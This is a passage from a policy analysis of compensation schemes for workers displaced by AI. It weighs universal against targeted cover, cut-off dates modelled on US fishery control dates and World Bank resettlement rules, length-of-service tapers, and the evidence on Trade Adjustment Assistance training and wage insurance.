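Many late entrants are not seeking compensation. Song and colleagues used the US government's household survey for 2018 to 2024 to follow people who changed occupation, looking only at occupations highly exposed to AI. They report that workers who left a declining occupation were 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining one than a growing one.

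The 5.2 figure comes from a model that adjusts for workers' characteristics and the size of each destination occupation. Compared with people who left stable occupations, people who left declining ones had 2.44 times the odds of entering a declining occupation instead of a stable one, and 0.47 times the odds of entering a growing occupation instead of a stable one. Dividing 2.44 by 0.47 gives 5.2. Without these adjustments, 38% of those who left declining occupations entered another declining one, about 34% a stable one and about 28% a growing one. So for every person who entered a growing occupation, about 1.4 entered another declining one, not 5.2.

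The model predicts that 43% of people who moved from a declining to a growing occupation would reach one that typically pays at least 5% more, compared with 30% of those who moved to another declining occupation. The study doesn't show that AI caused this pattern. Much of its data predates ChatGPT, and it includes people who left their jobs by choice as well as those who lost them.

The published shares imply that about 40% of people who changed occupation and ended up in a declining one had come from another declining one. For example, a call-centre worker who loses her job to software might become a claims adjuster because the work is similar and an insurer will hire her. If a cut-off date excludes everyone who joined after the threat was known, she gets nothing when the insurer automates too. Without a cut-off date, she may be compensated twice. Neither result fits what happened to her,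 which is one loss in two stages. A scheme could treat her years in both occupations as a single record, but that works only if both are on its list of qualifying occupations.

A list of jobs at risk will also miss damage to careers. Brookings' *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* finds that almost half of the routes to better-paid work from "Gateway" jobs, which have helped people build skills, are highly exposed to AI. A customer service clerk may keep her job but lose the promotion she was working towards, and no list would cover her because she has not been displaced.

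### Covering every displaced worker

Leibenluft, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, an inequality research organisation, argues that most help for people displaced by AI should in practice be universal. AI is likely to reshape jobs in many industries at once, so trying to separate the workers it displaces from others who lose their jobs would be slow and often inaccurate. He also thinks it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. He says officials running trade adjustment assistance "spent more time and energy trying to keep the wrong workers out" than was good for the workers it was meant to help. Paying some ineligible workers would have done less harm, because they had lost their jobs too. He would add targeted help for those who face unusual harm.

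The Argument's essay argues that nobody knows which workers AI will affect, so the government should strengthen unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state, and let it respond to whatever happens. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", it concludes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* likewise calls stronger social insurance one of the most effective ways to ease job transitions.

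In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) proposes both a targeted scheme and a universal one. An AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A tax on the digital sector would finance a Digital Dividend, a small cash payment to everyone, which the government could raise if jobs became scarce across the whole economy. The insurance needs a cause test or a list, which raises the difficulties described above. Because everyone would receive the dividend, it avoids these difficulties, would reach graduates who were never hired, and gives no one a reason to enter a declining occupation.

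Paying everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, reduces the incentive to enter an occupation at risk from AI but doesn't remove it. Suppose the government pays $30,000 for any job loss. A new claims adjuster with a 40% chance of losing her job can expect $12,000, while someone in a safer job with a 10% chance can expect $3,000. The adjuster's expected payment is still $9,000 higher, only a quarter less than the $12,000 gap there would be if her job loss qualified and the other worker's didn't.

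Most of the reduction comes from dividing the same budget among more job losses. Paying $30,000 for each of the 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI would cost about $4.3 billion. Dividing that amount among all 692,510 announced cuts would provide about $6,170 each. The advantage of the riskier job would then fall to about $1,850, which would persuade few people to choose a $60,000 job they didn't otherwise want.

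The same arithmetic is the main objection to universal cover. An adjuster whose skills have lost their value would get $6,170 instead of the $30,000 a targeted scheme would pay her. Paying everyone $30,000 would cost nearly $21 billion, and more in reality because employers don't announce every layoff. Some of that money would go to people who could get similar jobs nearby. Leibenluft accepts that workers who lost their jobs to trade suffered more, in some respects, than other displaced workers, and AI might have the same effect. Contrary to Leibenluft, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* concludes that uneven effects call for targeted policy rather than sweeping intervention.

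Existing programmes would also have to improve before they provided universal cover. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages, and some states stop paying after 12 weeks. New graduates and the self-employed usually get nothing. When Congress opened the system to the self-employed during the pandemic, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose as high as 88%, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. But even under this broad federal rule, the share varied widely by state, with 90% in California and 25% in Florida. The most direct way to reach beginners is a jobseeker's allowance, also mentioned in that article,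 which is a modest weekly payment for people looking for work who don't qualify for unemployment insurance.

A universal programme could still use a list to decide who gets services, though not who gets cash. Leibenluft suggests offering to help workers in high-risk occupations change careers before they are laid off. Like any support, this makes a listed occupation slightly more attractive to join. But people use it by leaving, so it counteracts the incentive to stay and wait for a payment. Listing an occupation by mistake also does less harm, because few radiologists with plenty of work would sign up to retrain.

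The table compares the rules for a scheme that pays cash after a layoff.

| Rule | Incentive to enter late | Likely errors | Speed | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause test | Moderate, because claimants can't be sure of passing | Rejects genuine AI losses, and relies on what employers admit | Slow, with a decision on each layoff | Colleagues with equal losses may get different answers |
| Published list | Strongest, because people can see where the money will go | Includes occupations that keep growing and leaves out some that collapse | Fast once the list exists | Favours people whose occupation made the list |
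| Every displaced worker | Weakest, mainly if the payment is small | Pays people who would soon find similar work | Fast if the benefit system works | Same rule for everyone, but too little for those whose skills lost their value |

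## Setting a cut-off date and length-of-service rules

Whichever losses a scheme covers, the government can remove the incentive for late entry by paying only people who joined the occupation before anyone knew about the payment. Suppose it announces in June 2027 that it will compensate claims adjusters who lose their jobs to AI, as long as they started before 1 January 2027. A jobseeker who hears the announcement can't qualify by joining, so she judges the job as she would have without the scheme, including the risk of losing it to AI.

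If the government sets the date at 31 December 2027 instead, she has six months to enter the occupation. Starting one day late would lose her a claim with an expected value of $12,000. People who would have become adjusters in 2028 will try to start sooner, and a few others will join only for the claim. A future cut-off date can therefore cause more entry in the months before it than a scheme with no date, because without a date nobody has to hurry to qualify.

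Even a past cut-off date leaves room for speculation if it falls after the first credible rumours of compensation. An earlier date prevents this but excludes more people who joined without thinking about compensation. An adjuster who started in 2024, before anyone had promised compensation, cannot have joined because of such a promise, so excluding her does nothing to prevent induced entry. The only argument for excluding her is that she knew AI threatened her job. A government that cares mainly about incentives should therefore set the cut-off at the first serious public discussion of compensation rather than at the release of ChatGPT.

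### Control dates in US fisheries

American fishery regulators have dealt with the problem of late entry since at least 1990. Eight regional councils write the plans for fisheries in federal waters, and the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and implements them. When a council starts to consider limiting who may fish, it often chooses a control date. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) describes the date as notice to the public that fishing after it may not count towards qualifying. The Service announces the date in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, through an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", which comes before any draft rule.

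The date is usually already past when the notice appears. The council for Alaska's waters asked for a control date for Bering Sea cod on 11 December 2005, and the notice of 16 February 2006 named that same day. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Exclusive Economic Zone Off Alaska* (2006) says openly that the aim was to discourage speculative entry, and describes how the speculation works:

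1. Regulators treat a record of landing fish as a sign that someone depends on the fishery, and tend to give future rights to people who have one.
2. Someone who has never fished for cod may therefore start "for the sole purpose of establishing a record".
3. If the council then limits entry, she gets a right for little or nothing that later newcomers will have to buy, at the expense of owners who have invested far more.
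4. Meanwhile her boat adds to the pressure on fish that the fleet is already catching as fast as it should.

The notice does not bind the council, which may pick a different date or none, give different weight to fishing before and after the date, or do nothing at all. Fishing before the date guarantees nothing either. The date is not binding because the council has not yet chosen a policy when the notice appears, and the law requires analysis, public comment and the Service's approval before any limit takes effect. A binding date would decide part of the policy before that process began.

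A warning about a cut-off date can change what people do even if they doubt the government will keep to it. If the jobseeker thinks there is a three in four chance that it will, her $12,000 claim has an expected value of $3,000. The warning also costs almost nothing to issue. A government considering compensation for AI displacement could publish one on the day it opens a consultation, years before it decides whom to pay and how much.

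The warning has to reach people in time, though, and regulators were sometimes slow to publish it. *Control Dates Established by the Gulf of Mexico, South Atlantic*, which lists dates for the south-eastern United States from 1990 to 2010, gives a date of 15 June 2004 for South Atlantic king mackerel, but that date did not appear in the Federal Register until December 2006. Anyone who entered the fishery in those two and a half years without following the council's meetings had no official notice that their entry might not count.

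### Whether people heeded the dates

Regulators believe that people rush in when they expect rights to follow. The Pacific Fishery Management Council says there is "often a rush to enter" a fishery when a new plan is being prepared, and it chose a control date for tuna, swordfish and sharks in 2000 partly for that reason. This is the judgement of experienced officials, but they give no figures to support it.

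The fishery for Pacific whiting, a cheap white fish, is better documented. In January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service announced a control date of 6 November 2003 for a planned system of tradable catch shares. According to the Service's *Fisheries Off West Coast States* (2007), several new boats still joined the fleet that delivers to plants on shore in 2006, and that fishery had to close earlier than expected. But the price of whiting had risen from $77 a ton in 2004 to $137 in 2006, and some Alaskan boats could now fish off the West Coast in spring because they had guaranteed shares of pollock for later in the summer. Both were good reasons to fish for whiting even without any hope of future rights. The control date was never meant to keep out boats attracted by higher prices. It can only remove the extra reason to enter that comes from expecting a reward.

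A rise in entry after an announcement can also have causes other than a rush to beat the deadline. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* examines a protected area that the US government created off New England in 2016. In the two months between the announcement and the closure, tuna boats appeared inside the area at a time of year when none had fished there in 2014 or 2015. Effort just outside the boundary rose by as much, because fishing was good in that part of the ocean that autumn. Likewise, if hiring of adjusters rises in the months after a compensation scheme is announced, an official should first check whether it also rose in similar jobs that the scheme doesn't cover.

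None of these cases compares similar fisheries with and without a control date, so the deterrent effect remains unmeasured. The argument for a past date rests on its logic, which is strong because nobody can respond to an incentive that no longer exists. Its weak point is that people may not believe the government will keep to the date.

### Keeping to the date

The whiting date stayed in place, but only after ten years of argument. The share system took more than five years to design and began in January 2011. Boats' shares depended on their catches up to 2003. Several companies that had fished much more in the years just before 2010 sued. In 2011 a district court found that the Service had not explained why it used 2003 for boats and 2004 for processing plants, and sent the decision back. The council looked again at qualifying periods ending in 2007 and 2010, heard more than seven hours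 of public testimony, and kept the old dates.

Ikuta (2016), writing for the appeal court in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker*, upheld them and accepted two of the Service's reasons that apply directly to job schemes. First, if regulators regularly announced control dates and then abandoned them, each new date would encourage people to fish harder. Second, a later date would reward people who had speculated at the expense of those who had heeded the warning.

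Pacific Dawn (2014), one of the companies that sued, argued that an old cut-off date favours people who no longer fish over people who now depend on the fishery. It pointed to 34 permit holders, almost a fifth of those who received shares, who had taken no part in the whiting fishery since 2003. The Service replied that most of them were active in other fisheries or held the permits as an investment, and that only 1.5% of permits were truly inactive. A scheme for displaced workers would mostly avoid this problem. A former claims adjuster who is now a nurse couldn't collect, however long she worked in claims before the date, because she no longer has a claims job to lose to AI.

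An old cut-off date can also be a problem because the reason for the scheme may disappear while the government is still designing it. In 2013 the Service set a control date of 2 August for *Illex*, a squid caught off the Atlantic coast, again to discourage speculative entry and investment. In 2020 the regional council adopted a plan, based largely on landings up to 2013, that would have cut the number of boats with no limit on their catch per trip from 75 to 39. National Marine Fisheries Service (2022) rejected the plan because the permitted catch had grown by two-thirds since 2018, the fleet had consistently caught its full quota only after 2013, and the plan would have imposed costs on 36 boats without stopping the race for squid. The council asked for a fuller explanation in January 2023, and it may still submit a revised plan. The rejection depended on much more than the date, but it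 shows the risk of using figures from before a fishery changed to decide who should benefit.

Regulators also replace control dates with later ones. West Coast fishing boats without a limited-entry permit got a control date of November 1999 and then another of September 2006. Someone who ignored the first date and started fishing in 2002 had still entered before the second. After a few such cases, people would learn that waiting out a date can work.

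Pressure to move the date would probably be stronger with jobs, because staff turn over. If 15% of adjusters leave and are replaced each year, and long-serving staff are as likely to leave as new recruits, then after five years 56% of the workforce will have joined since the date (1 − 0.85⁵). The real share would be lower, because new recruits leave more often and employers may not replace everyone. Even so, many voters would have lost a job to AI and been refused compensation. The government of the day would then be tempted to move the date, which is a familiar problem of time inconsistency.

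### Cut-off dates when people have to move

Development banks face a similar problem when they finance a dam or road that displaces people. If everyone living on the site gets a new house, outsiders may put up huts there once they hear about the project. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Standard 5 requires the borrowing government to set a cut-off date together with a census of the people affected. The government must document the date well and publicise it across the area at regular intervals, in local languages and in both written and unwritten forms. It must also post warnings that people who settle there after the date may be removed. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, has a similar rule.

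A resettlement cut-off date settles eligibility, while a fishery control date only warns that it might. The borrower owes nothing to people who arrive after the cut-off date, provided it set the date clearly and made it public. A fishery council only has to give notice of the control date, and fishers have to follow the meetings themselves.

The census is the more useful model because it records who was there on the day, whereas control date notices advise fishers to keep their own records. A government could ask every employer in the occupations concerned to file one list of staff, job titles and starting dates as of the cut-off date. Early filing would help because an insurer that closes its claims department in 2032 may have no usable records from 2026, or may itself have closed. It would also record people's job titles before anyone had a reason to change them.

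The World Bank also requires help for people who have no legal right to the land they live on, if they were there by the cut-off date. They aren't paid for the land, but they receive other assistance and compensation for what they built. An equivalent AI scheme would cover people who were doing the work without an employment contract.

### Counting years of service

A date alone divides people into those who qualify and those who don't, so a person who started a month before it has the same claim as someone with twenty years behind her. A length-of-service rule can grade the payment:

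payment = covered loss × min(1, years worked before the date ÷ N)

The scheme pays each worker a share of her covered loss, which could be a fixed sum or a portion of lost wages. Her share is the number of years she worked before the cut-off date divided by the number of years required for full payment, capped at 100%. If full payment requires ten years, an adjuster who had worked four years before the date gets 40%, or $12,000 on a covered loss of $30,000. Someone who joined after the date gets nothing. The adjuster's share stays at 40% whether her employer lays her off next month or in five years, so staying on does not increase it.

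The table compares this taper with two common alternatives. One is a cliff, which pays the full amount to people with at least five years of service before the cut-off date and nothing to everyone else. The other is a taper that counts service up to the layoff. The cut-off date is 1 January 2027, and each worker loses her job on 1 January 2030.

| Worker | Taper, years before the date | Cliff at five years | Taper, years up to the layoff |
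|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years at the date | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years at the date | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| 4 years 11 months at the date | 49% | 0% | 79% |
| 4 years at the date | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Joined 1 January 2028 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

For an adjuster who falls just short of five years, one more month of service is worth $30,000 under the cliff and $250 under the taper. A cliff based on a past date doesn't distort anyone's choices, since nobody can go back and work an extra month in 2026. But it gives people just below the line a strong reason to dispute their starting date, and it treats nearly identical careers very differently. The cliff is simpler to administer, because an official needs to establish only that someone passed five years, not exactly how long she worked.

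A five-year service minimum creates a much worse cliff if the scheme counts service up to the layoff. An adjuster with four and a half years would have a strong reason to stay for another six months. If her employer had to pay part of the compensation, it would save money by dismissing her before she reached five years.

Counting service up to the layoff is less harmful with a taper, but it still rewards waiting, because each extra year adds 10 percentage points, or $3,000, until the worker reaches ten years. It also pays newcomers, since a person who joins now and loses the job after a year collects $3,000. If the chance of that is 40%, the promise is worth $1,200 to her, a tenth of what a flat $30,000 would be worth. A taper therefore removes most of the incentive for late entry even without a cut-off date, and the date removes the rest.

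Counting only the years worked before a past date still leaves workers with a reason to stay, because they must be laid off to collect. With an even chance of losing the job within the year, waiting is worth $6,000 on average to the adjuster with four years of service and $15,000 to a colleague with ten, so the formula gives the longest-serving workers the strongest reason to stay. To remove this incentive, the government would have to let workers keep some of their claim when they resign.

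A smaller N treats younger workers better but costs more. If the people an employer lays off had between zero and twenty years of service at the cut-off date, spread evenly, the scheme pays 87.5% of all covered losses with N = 5, 75% with N = 10, and 50% with N = 20. A smaller N also brings the taper closer to a cliff, because each month of service below N adds more to the payment.

Service is only a rough measure of what someone loses. Someone with fifteen years in an occupation has more skill tied to it and may find it harder to start again, but someone who qualified last year may still owe the cost of her training. The taper also counts seniority twice if the covered loss already rises with it. Suppose N is ten years, and the covered loss is $30,000 for a ten-year adjuster and $15,000 for a four-year adjuster. The four-year adjuster lost half as much but receives $6,000, a fifth of her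 colleague's payment. A scheme that insures lost wages should therefore use a smaller N than one that starts from the same sum for everyone.

### Cases the formula handles badly

A student who is halfway through training on the cut-off date has invested in the occupation but has no years of work. Fishery regulators have faced the same problem with people who had invested money but not yet caught or processed any fish. For the whiting shares, they counted processing plants' records up to 2004 instead of 2003, partly because some owners had invested before the announcement and their plants only began to build up a record in those two years. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2022) proposed something similar for squid boats in the plan that the Service rejected. A boat would normally have needed to land 500,000 pounds in one year to keep unlimited access. A boat whose owner had bought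 and installed refrigeration or freezing equipment in the nineteen months before the control date would have needed to land only 200,000 pounds in 2013.

Both rules accepted investment made before the date but still required some activity afterwards. A job scheme could do the same by counting each year of training begun before the date as, say, half a year of work, once the trainee has taken a job in the occupation. A trainee who had completed three years would get 15%. This suits licences and apprenticeships that lead to one occupation but works badly for general degrees, because a business graduate could claim credit in a dozen occupations. The course must also have started before the rule is announced, or people will enrol in order to qualify, which is easier than taking a job. Colleges keep dated enrolment records, so this would be easy to check.

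If a scheme requires people to have been at work on the cut-off date or shortly before it, those returning from illness or childcare lose out. Kleinfeld (1996), in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, a judgment on catch shares for Alaskan halibut and sablefish, describes a fisherman who had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992. To receive a share, a boat owner or leaseholder had to have landed one of the two species in 1988, 1989 or 1990. He had fished for salmon elsewhere in those years, so he got nothing. The court called the case "troubling and difficult" but upheld the rule.

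The service formula can protect people who were out of the occupation on the cut-off date if it counts all their years before that date, not just recent ones. Suppose a claims adjuster with six years' experience left in 2024 to look after a child, came back in 2028 and lost her job in 2030. The formula gives her 60%. A rule that required her to be working as an adjuster on 1 January 2027 would give her nothing, the same as someone who had never handled a claim. The scheme should also count leave during which workers kept their jobs, so that they don't lose credit because they were ill.

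Freelancers without records are harder to assess. The halibut scheme gave shares to people who owned or leased boats and none to crew members, partly because each crew member's catch was difficult to document. The judges found it sensible to argue that crew members are as much fishermen as owners are, but they accepted the decision. An independent adjuster who works for several insurers could be excluded for the same reason. Her best evidence would be tax returns she filed before the announcement, because nobody can backdate those. They may not show what kind of work her income came from, so she would also need invoices or statements from clients. A freelancer who never declared the income would have no claim. This is harsh on someone who was paid in cash and didn't understand the rules, but accepting unsupported statements would encourage false ones.

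Some people enter after the cut-off date without any realistic chance of knowing about it. In the whiting fishery, the Service gave processing plants the extra year partly because it accepted that they had not been clearly warned until 2005 that the date might apply to them. Testing what each late entrant knew would be as slow and unreliable as testing whether AI took her job, but simple rules can cover most of the honest cases. For example, the scheme could treat anyone who had accepted a job offer before the announcement as having started on the cut-off date.

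The government could also help people undo a decision instead of paying them as incumbents. In 2007, when the Service barred boats with no whiting record from entering that year's fishery, it let people who had combined several permits for use on one boat separate them again. Another owner, who had transferred a permit to a boat that the new rule kept out, could transfer it back. The government could similarly refund the fees of a trainee who enrolled a month before the announcement if she leaves the course. The refund would return her to where she was without giving anyone a reason to enrol.

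No cut-off date or length-of-service formula can help young people whom employers never hired. They have no years of service, and counting their training as service would do little because they have no lost wage to multiply it by. The government could pay them a share of their training costs, but it would still have to work out whom AI had kept out of a job. A general jobseeker's allowance would not require this.

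### Whether late entrants chose the risk

The argument for excluding late entrants is that they joined despite a warning and may have received a higher wage for doing so, the obsolescence rent. The Service's point about people who heeded the warning also applies. A school leaver who wanted to be an adjuster might have read that the job might not last and trained as a dental assistant for less money. If the government later compensates those who ignored the same news, she will have given up income to avoid a loss for which they are compensated.

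But the warning has to be specific enough to act on. By Gupta and Kumar's scores, "AI may take this job" applies to most office work, which makes it too broad to help anyone choose a job. Warnings about particular jobs have been wrong, such as the advice against training in radiology. People who joined during a hiring slump may also have received no wage premium.

Some late entrants also had little choice. American states generally stop unemployment benefit for people who refuse suitable work. A call-centre worker who loses her job to software and is offered one as a claims adjuster may have to take it or lose her benefit. It would be odd for one public programme to push her into the occupation and another to refuse her compensation for entering it.

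The objections to a strict cut-off date are strongest for people who had few alternatives or needed years of training, and weakest for people who had other options and could learn the job in a month. A promised payment mainly attracts the second group, so a strict date is least unfair to the people it most needs to deter. Where training is long, treating late entrants more generously would draw in few extra people.

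A compromise is to count years worked after the date at a reduced weight, which the cod notice allowed for. The squid plan also had a second tier, with a limit of 62,000 pounds a trip, for boats that had landed at least 100,000 pounds in any year up to 2018, which was five years after the control date. If each later year counted as a quarter of a year, an adjuster who joined two years before her layoff would get 5% of $30,000, or $1,500. A jobseeker with a 40% chance of losing the job after a year would value the promise at $300, which is too little to influence anyone. The payment would also be little comfort to the worker who received it. Its main use might be political, since excluded workers who receive something have less reason to demand that the government move the date.

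Late entrants also lose less from exclusion if ordinary unemployment insurance and retraining are good, because the cut-off date denies them only the extra payment that incumbents get. The smaller that payment is, the less it matters whether excluding them is fair.

### One date or several

A single national date is the simplest option. It needs only one announcement and doesn't reveal which occupations the government expects to shrink. But the date stays fixed while the technology keeps changing. Suppose the date is 1 January 2027, and a woman becomes a paralegal in 2029, when few people think the work is in danger. If AI takes her job in 2036, she has no claim despite seven years of good-faith service. Eventually the scheme would cover only older workers.

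A separate date for each occupation, set when the government first lists it, would treat her better. If paralegals joined the list in 2035 with a date at the start of that year, she would have six years and get 60%. But people can try to predict each listing, and newcomers might move to whichever occupation they expect to be listed next. This has happened in fisheries. Officials set the tuna and shark date partly because they feared that tight limits on groundfish and salmon would push boats into tuna and shark fishing. The Alaskan boats that turned to whiting had just gained secure shares of pollock.

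Separate dates also require boundaries between occupations, which people will contest. The Pacific council first asked the Service to keep only certain Alaskan boats out of the whiting fishery. The Service refused because other new boats had helped cause the early closure. An insurer's claims adjusters and claims examiners may do much the same work, and a date that applied to only one title would be just as hard to defend.

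The government could reduce the guessing by fixing a rule in advance, such as setting each occupation's cut-off date two years before its listing. Someone who joins now would earn credit only if the listing is more than two years away. If it came in three years, she would have one year of credited service and receive 10% of the covered loss, or $3,000. Even if she were sure of losing the job, that is a small payment for spending three years in an occupation she didn't otherwise want. Because the taper keeps payments to late entrants small, the government can set separate dates for each occupation without starting a rush.

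The scheme would still have to decide how to treat people who move between listed occupations. A woman might work eight years in a call centre and then two as an adjuster, in each case before that occupation's cut-off date. Counting only her years as an adjuster would give her 20% of a full claim, while counting both jobs would give her 100%. The scheme should combine them only if she lost the earlier job rather than leaving it by choice. Otherwise, anyone with ten years in one listed occupation could move to whichever job seemed likely to disappear next and keep a full claim.

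## Choosing the form and size of the payment

A cut-off date and a service formula determine who has a claim and how much of it they keep, but the government must still decide what a displaced worker has to do to collect. It can pay her a lump sum, support her income until she finds work, top up her wage if her new job pays less, fund a course, or pay her to leave her old occupation permanently. Each form rewards a different decision, and newcomers gain far more from some forms than from others.

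### One worker under five forms of payment

A 45-year-old claims adjuster who earned $60,000 a year and has enough service for a full claim loses her job to software. The best job she can find outside claims pays $40,000. If her pay never recovers, she loses $20,000 a year until she retires at 65, which is worth about $272,000 today at 4% interest. If she closes the gap steadily over ten years, she loses about $110,000 in all.

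The table shows what she would collect under each form of payment. The terms are invented but close to those of past American programmes. The last column gives the amounts if another insurer hires her almost immediately at her old pay.

| Form and terms | $40,000 job after six months | $40,000 job after a year | Adjuster job at $60,000 after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
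| Income support at half her old pay, for up to a year | $15,000 | $30,000 | $2,500 |
| Wage insurance at half the gap, for up to two years | $20,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Paid training, with $15,000 a year to live on for up to two years | $7,500, if she drops the course | $15,000, if she drops the course | $1,250, if she drops the course |
| $30,000 for leaving claims work for good | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

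The last column matters most for late entry. A woman who is back at her old pay within a month has lost $5,000, so a $30,000 lump sum leaves her $25,000 better off than if she had kept her job. Someone who joins a threatened occupation to collect the payment would hope for this outcome. Income support replaces half of the woman's loss, and wage insurance gives her nothing because she is back at her old pay. A payment that covers only part of a loss can't make a layoff profitable, although it makes the risk of one easier to accept.

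A lump sum works well after a worker loses her job. She keeps it whatever she does next, so it gives her no reason to turn down a job or hurry into a bad one, and she can spend it on debts, a move or a course. Before the job loss, however, it gives the newcomer a $12,000 incentive to enter and the incumbent who is considering leaving a $15,000 incentive to stay.

Income support is worth less to both of them, at $6,000 and $7,500 if they expect to be out of work for six months. Its weakness comes after she loses her job, because it pays her only while she is out of work. Half of her old pay is $577 a week and the new job pays $769, so she would work full time for an extra $192 a week before tax. It is uncertain how much longer this keeps people out of work. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reviews research suggesting that each extra week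 of available benefit lengthens unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 weeks. On that evidence, 26 more weeks of benefit would keep people out of work for about 3 to 13 weeks longer.

One way to limit this cost is to pay for longer only when jobs are scarce. Senate Democrats introduced a bill in October 2026 that would extend unemployment benefits from the usual maximum of 26 weeks to 52 when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That trigger would respond to a national slump but give no extra help to adjusters whose occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy was hiring.

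### What paid training achieved

Training is meant to help displaced workers find better jobs than they otherwise would. The two main studies of TAA-funded training appear to contradict each other.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained*, estimated the effect on earnings by comparing lenient and strict investigators, as described earlier. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions that investigator had approved. A petition was about 6 percentage points more likely to succeed if its investigator's approval rate was 10 points higher. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through Census Bureau earnings records.

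Workers whose petitions succeeded gave up roughly $10,000 of income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions failed. About two-thirds of the gain came from being employed more often and a third from higher pay. The yearly gain was largest soon after training and had disappeared by the tenth year, except among people from states where courses ran longer. Hyman attributes this to short vocational courses teaching skills that soon went out of date. In areas with high unemployment, successful petitioners were also 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to a different local labour market.

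D'Amico and Schochet summarise the official evaluation of TAA, which two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, carried out for the Labor Department. It covered workers whose petitions the department approved between November 2005 and October 2006. The evaluators compared participants with unemployment insurance claimants who could not get TAA, matched on age, education, work history and local area. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about the same as the comparison group or about $3,300 less, depending on which claimants the evaluators used. D'Amico and Schochet put the net loss to society, counting lost output as well as the cost of the programme, at $53,802 per participant, about half of which fell on the participants.

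Hyman's $50,000 gain counts only earnings, over ten years, while the evaluation's $53,802 loss covers four years and also includes the cost of courses, services and administration. After accounting for costs, Hyman put the return to society at between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund the program harm the economy. Even by this favourable estimate, TAA training was a modest public investment. Workers' private return was close to 50% a year because the public paid for their courses and supported them.

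Researchers still disagree about whether participants earned more after they finished, partly because of the recession. About half of the trainees in the evaluation finished their courses after the recession had begun, when many people in the comparison group had already found work. Hyman's data, by contrast, covered two decades of layoffs, including years when the economy was good.

The comparison groups probably explain another part. People chose whether to take up TAA, and a laid-off worker with a good job offer had little reason to. Matching on age and work history doesn't account for such offers, so the participants may have had worse prospects from the start. Hyman avoided this problem by comparing everyone covered by approved petitions with everyone covered by rejected ones, whether or not they trained. That makes Hyman's comparison more convincing, although its results mainly apply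 to workers whose petitions could have gone either way.

The shorter follow-up probably does not explain most of the gap, because Hyman's gains were largest in the first years after training, which the evaluation also covered. D'Amico and Schochet warn that four years may be too short to judge training, but a longer follow-up would have made the programme look worthwhile only if the gains had lasted. The evaluators estimated that, just to break even themselves, participants needed to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

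The evaluation also separated people who trained from those who only drew income support, who made up about half of all participants. The second group's employment and earnings stayed below those of their comparison group for all four years. Some of them were close to retirement and never expected to work again, so the support didn't cause the whole gap. Still, the result gives little reason to offer long income support without conditions.

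A two-year course is risky for the 45-year-old adjuster. She gives up 18 months in the $40,000 job, or $60,000, and receives $30,000 to live on, so she starts $30,000 behind. Suppose the course leads to a job at $50,000, and the $10,000 advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over eight years, much as Hyman's gains did. She then earns an extra $40,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead. But in the evaluation, only 37% of the trainees who had jobs in the fourth year were working in the occupation they had trained for. If only those trainees gain, her expected increase in earnings is $14,800, which is less than the $30,000 shortfall, so she would do better to take the job now. A younger worker has more years to benefit only if the new skills keep their value.

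Paid training attracts few speculators because they would have to spend two years in a classroom to benefit from it. But it gives incumbents some reason to wait for a layoff, since they would have to pay for the course themselves if they left earlier. A government that wants them to move early should offer the course while they are still employed, which would remove that reason.

### Paying people who take a lower-paid job

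Wage insurance pays people only after they have found work. If the old wage is w₀, the new wage is w and the scheme covers a share s of the difference, the worker's total pay while the insurance lasts is

w + s × (w₀ − w)

With s at a half, the adjuster's total income in the $40,000 job is $50,000. Economic theory predicts that she will accept a lower-paid job sooner, and that she will search harder because any offer is worth more to her. Waiting also costs her money if the scheme's time limit can start before she finds a job. Under TAA's version, the two years began when a worker found a job or used up ordinary unemployment benefit, whichever came first, so a year's wait cuts her payment in the table from $20,000 to $15,000.

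The best evidence on whether wage insurance works comes from an age limit in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered the insurance only to people who were at least 50 when they started a new job. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used earnings records for 76,500 workers whose employers had been the subject of TAA petitions. They compared people just above the limit with people just below it, leaving out those so close to 50 that they would soon have qualified.

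American disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and people who receive it work less, which complicates the comparison. To account for this, the researchers measured the same jump at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected, who could get disability insurance but not wage insurance. They subtracted that jump from the one among workers with approved petitions.

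The results were large:

- Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four.
- They spent about three months less out of work before their first new job, compared with nearly 18 months for those just too young.
- Over four years they earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, which is 27% more than the $68,630 that those just too young earned.

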